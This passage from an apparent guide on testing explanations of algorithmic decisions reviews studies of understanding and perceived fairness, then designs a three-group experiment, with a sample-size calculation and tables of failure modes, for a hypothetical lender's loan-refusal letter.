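Self-ratings can also fail to show what people have learned. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published in a journal in 2026) reports a study of 43 people without technical knowledge of AI. Twelve worked alone and 31 in eight groups. The participants examined a system that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, but privacy objections stopped the plan. The system was a logistic regression, like the invented lender's formula.

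The explanation consisted of 36 questions with short answers, each printed on its own sheet. They covered the system's data, how it worked, how staff would use it and why the agency wanted it, at three levels of detail. Participants started with four sheets and asked for others as they needed them. They then answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald: whether he could change the data about him, whether the system would rate his chances as high, medium or low, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal.

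In the published scores, people who worked alone answered an average of 3.2 of the four questions correctly, and people in groups answered 2.2. Guessing would average about 1.7, since two questions had two possible answers and two had three. One group of job trainers and their colleagues got everything right, and without that group the average for people in groups falls to 1.8. Schmude and colleagues think people concentrated better alone. Several people working alone calculated Harald's exact score, which none of the groups did.

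Differences in education and time may explain part of the gap. All but one of the people who worked alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups. Those who worked alone also had 20 minutes for the questions, while the groups had 15. A group whose members were university-educated still did worse than the people who worked alone, so education is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

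Participants' average rating of their own understanding rose only from 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5 for people alone and stayed at 3.5 for people in groups, but many said they understood the system better. One said her understanding had been good before and was still good, but was now much better informed. As people learn more, they see how much there is to know, so they judge themselves by a higher standard. The ratings also did not show who had understood the system. Four people rated their understanding at 4 and got one question right, while three rated it at 2 and got three right.

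The eight participants in the two groups of job-seekers, the people the system would have made predictions about, averaged 1.5 correct answers, no better than guessing. One compared the texts to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." Others gave up and blamed themselves. An average over all participants would have hidden their low scores, so anyone who tests an explanation should report results separately for the people it is for.

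Groups were better at questioning the system's estimates, a skill the four questions didn't measure. In one group, a participant noticed a sheet comparing two job-seekers. The system gave a woman with a degree who worked in IT a 30% chance of employment, and a man with only compulsory schooling who worked as a cleaner 52%. The group began to discuss whether that made sense, which is how people start to contest a rule. A lender could therefore test whether individuals understand why they were refused, and whether groups can raise a sound objection to the policy.

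### What ratings of fairness can show

Many studies test whether an explanation makes a decision seem fairer. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a small but real decision. In 23 sessions, 71 people used a website to divide snacks and drinks that they could take home. Each person said how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm divided the items among them. Participants rated the fairness of the result three times: before any explanation, after the researchers had explained the algorithm and shown them everyone's preferences, and after they had had a chance to change the result together.

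The explanation made the result seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. One woman who had received most of the items wondered whether the other person had given them to her because she was a woman, until she saw that he had only wanted a few particular things. Others discovered that the items were unevenly shared, or that the algorithm used a principle of fairness they disagreed with. Being able to change the result consistently increased perceived fairness. But this step always came last and included a group discussion, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from being able to change the result.

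A good explanation should help people see when a decision is unfair, so a lower fairness rating can mean that the explanation worked. A better measure than the rating alone is whether the explanation widens the gap between ratings of fair and unfair decisions, which requires testing it on both.

Lee and colleagues also report that 12 people blamed the participants for bad results and excused the algorithm. One said that if you feel it's unfair, "that's your fault". Blaming the participants may be reasonable when they have just typed in their own preferences, but it would be worrying in a loan refusal, because an applicant who blames herself has less reason to check her record.

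Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, ran two experiments on government decisions, one about a refused visa and one about suspected welfare fraud. The experiments separated explainability from accessibility, which is roughly whether outsiders can inspect the algorithm. Explanations made the decisions seem more trustworthy. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the research in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed because the effect of explanations held up but accessibility also mattered, which it had not in the original.

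It is fairly well established that explanations can increase trust in official decisions. But ratings of trustworthiness can't be used to determine whether the people in these experiments were right to trust the decisions more.

Researchers can at least ask more precise questions. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) separated informational fairness (whether people think they got adequate information) from procedural fairness (whether they think the process was fair). Explanations improved informational fairness, and a chance to contest the decision improved procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either. A lender that asked rejected applicants only whether the decision was "fair" couldn't tell whether to rewrite its refusal letter or improve its appeals process.

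The outcome also affects people's answers. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with five styles of explanation. Fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style. A test of refusal letters should therefore include only people who have been refused, or who are playing someone who has.

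### A three-group test of the loan notice

The hypothetical lender could test Notice B, which gives true reasons and names a person responsible for them, before sending it out. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing a real explanation with both an empty one and none at all, because any difference between the real and empty explanations must come from the content.

Each participant plays the refused applicant and gets a folder with her application form, her bank statements and a link to her credit record. The bank statements show that she has paid everything on time. The credit record lists two missed payments, which belong to someone else with the same name. The lender then gives each participant one of three letters at random:

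- **True explanation:** Notice B, which mentions the two missed payments and says that they were enough for a refusal.
- **Empty explanation:** a letter of the same length, with the same signature, which says that the lender refused her because its formula, which takes her details into account, did not approve her application.
- **No explanation:** the decision alone.

All three letters invite her to correct mistakes by the same deadline. Otherwise Notice B might do better simply because it tells people they can object.

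Participants can write to the lender or do nothing, and they get a small bonus if they do what would help the applicant most. They count as having found the mistake if they write that the missed payments aren't the applicant's. The lender asks no questions until they have decided what to do, because a question about mistakes would be a hint. It then asks how satisfied they were and whether they felt respected. Questions that test their understanding come after these, since they might lower the ratings. The lender asks whether it would have approved the loan if it had removed the missed payments and changed nothing else (no), and whether it thought the applicant would probably repay (yes). Finally, everyone gets a second folder with no mistake in it and the same kind of letter, to show how often people report mistakes that don't exist.

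The lender should recruit people who have recently applied for credit, not its own staff. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) reports a study in which 96 people were given explanations of the outputs of a system that reads handwritten digits. People responded very differently to the explanations, and rated their helpfulness differently, when the digits were in Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know. Staff who handle credit records every day are in a similar position to people reading familiar digits.

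How many people does the test need? Suppose that 30% find the mistake without an explanation, because they open the credit record anyway, and the lender wants to be able to detect a rise to 45%. It uses the usual 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, and 0.375 is the average of the two rates:

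*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² / (0.45 − 0.30)²

This comes to (1.342 + 0.568)² / 0.0225, or about 162.1, so the lender needs 163 people in each group and 489 in all. It should expect about 49 people to find the mistake without an explanation and 73 with Notice B. Detecting a rise half as large, from 30% to 37.5%, would take 623 people per group. If the lender plans to claim success when Notice B beats either of the other letters, it has two chances of getting a positive result by luck. It should therefore test each comparison at the 2.5% level, which takes about 197 people per group.

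A rise of 15 points would be a good result, but most people with a mistake in their records would still miss it. The lender refused 800 people in the auditor's file. If 40 of them had a mistake in their records, about 12 would find it with a bare refusal and 18 with Notice B. The other 22 would depend on the lender to check its own data.

### Reading the results

| Who finds the mistake | Satisfaction | What it suggests |
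|---|---|---|
| More with the true letter than with either other letter | Highest with the true letter | The content helps, and people appreciate it |
| More with the true letter than with either other letter | Same for true and empty | The content helps, but satisfaction can't detect it |
| More with the true letter than with either other letter | Lower for true than for empty | The truth is less pleasant to read; keep the reasons and look at the wording |
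| Same for true and empty, fewer with none | Any | Getting some kind of reason makes people check, and the content adds little |
| Same for all three | Higher for true and empty than for none | Both letters soothe people without helping them |
| Fewer with the true letter than with none | Any | The letter is too long, or so confident that people don't question it |

When all three letters do equally well, the two questions about understanding help explain why. If people answer them correctly but miss the mistake, they probably assumed the record was right, and the lender could put the facts next to the invitation to correct them. If they answer incorrectly, the lender needs to rewrite the reasons.

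Suppose average satisfaction on a seven-point scale is 2.8 for a refusal with no explanation, 4.4 for the empty letter and 4.5 for Notice B. A lender that compared Notice B only with the unexplained refusal would conclude that its explanation had raised satisfaction by 1.7 points, although the empty letter raised it by 1.6. The two letters may still differ. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 points in favour of the empty letter to 0.4 points in favour of Notice B.

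How the lender should respond to such a result depends on why it explains its refusals. If it only wants applicants to accept the refusal, it may as well send the empty letter, which is quicker to write. If it wants them to find mistakes, it should judge the letters by the first column of the table and disregard satisfaction. If it owes applicants an explanation regardless of the effect on them, the empty letter fails even if everyone likes it.

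The lender could also show Notice B to the people who got the empty letter and ask whether their own letter gave them an answer. Some who were content at first will probably be annoyed. Their second opinion should count for more than their first because they now know what the lender left out, but it still can't settle what the lender should have told them.

### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows |
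|---|---|
| Jargon | People can't say in their own words why the lender refused the loan |
| True but misleading | People repeat the reasons correctly but think that removing the missed payments would have been enough |
| Empty | Satisfaction rises, while every other score stays where it was without an explanation |
| Too much information | People give up, miss the deadline or do worse than with a shorter letter |
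| Misplaced blame | People with the planted mistake say the refusal was the applicant's own fault and don't write |
| Suspicion without insight | People report as many mistakes in the folder that has none |
| Unusable advice | People pick a change that would work but say they could never make it |
| Wrong test audience | Staff do well and applicants do badly |
| Persuasive but false | People understand the letter perfectly, but its reasons fail the elimination test |

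Testing a letter on readers cannot reveal the last failure, because a false letter can be as clear and satisfying as a true one, so someone has to check the letter against the formula.

Applicants may also make sound complaints and see nothing happen, a failure that shows only after the lender starts sending the letter. The lender should therefore count real challenges, but the share that succeed is misleading. Suppose that ten people a year challenged a refusal with the old letter and eight got a mistake corrected, while with Notice B, 60 people challenge one and 30 get a mistake corrected. The success rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, but almost four times as many people have had a mistake corrected.

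Even the number of corrections is hard to interpret unless the lender knows how many mistakes there were to find. An auditor could check a random sample of refused applications each year, whether or not the applicants complained. If the sample contains 20 mistakes and only five of those applicants wrote in, the letter still isn't helping most of the people who need it. Without such a sample, the lender couldn't tell whether a drop in complaints meant it was making fewer mistakes or fewer people were noticing them.
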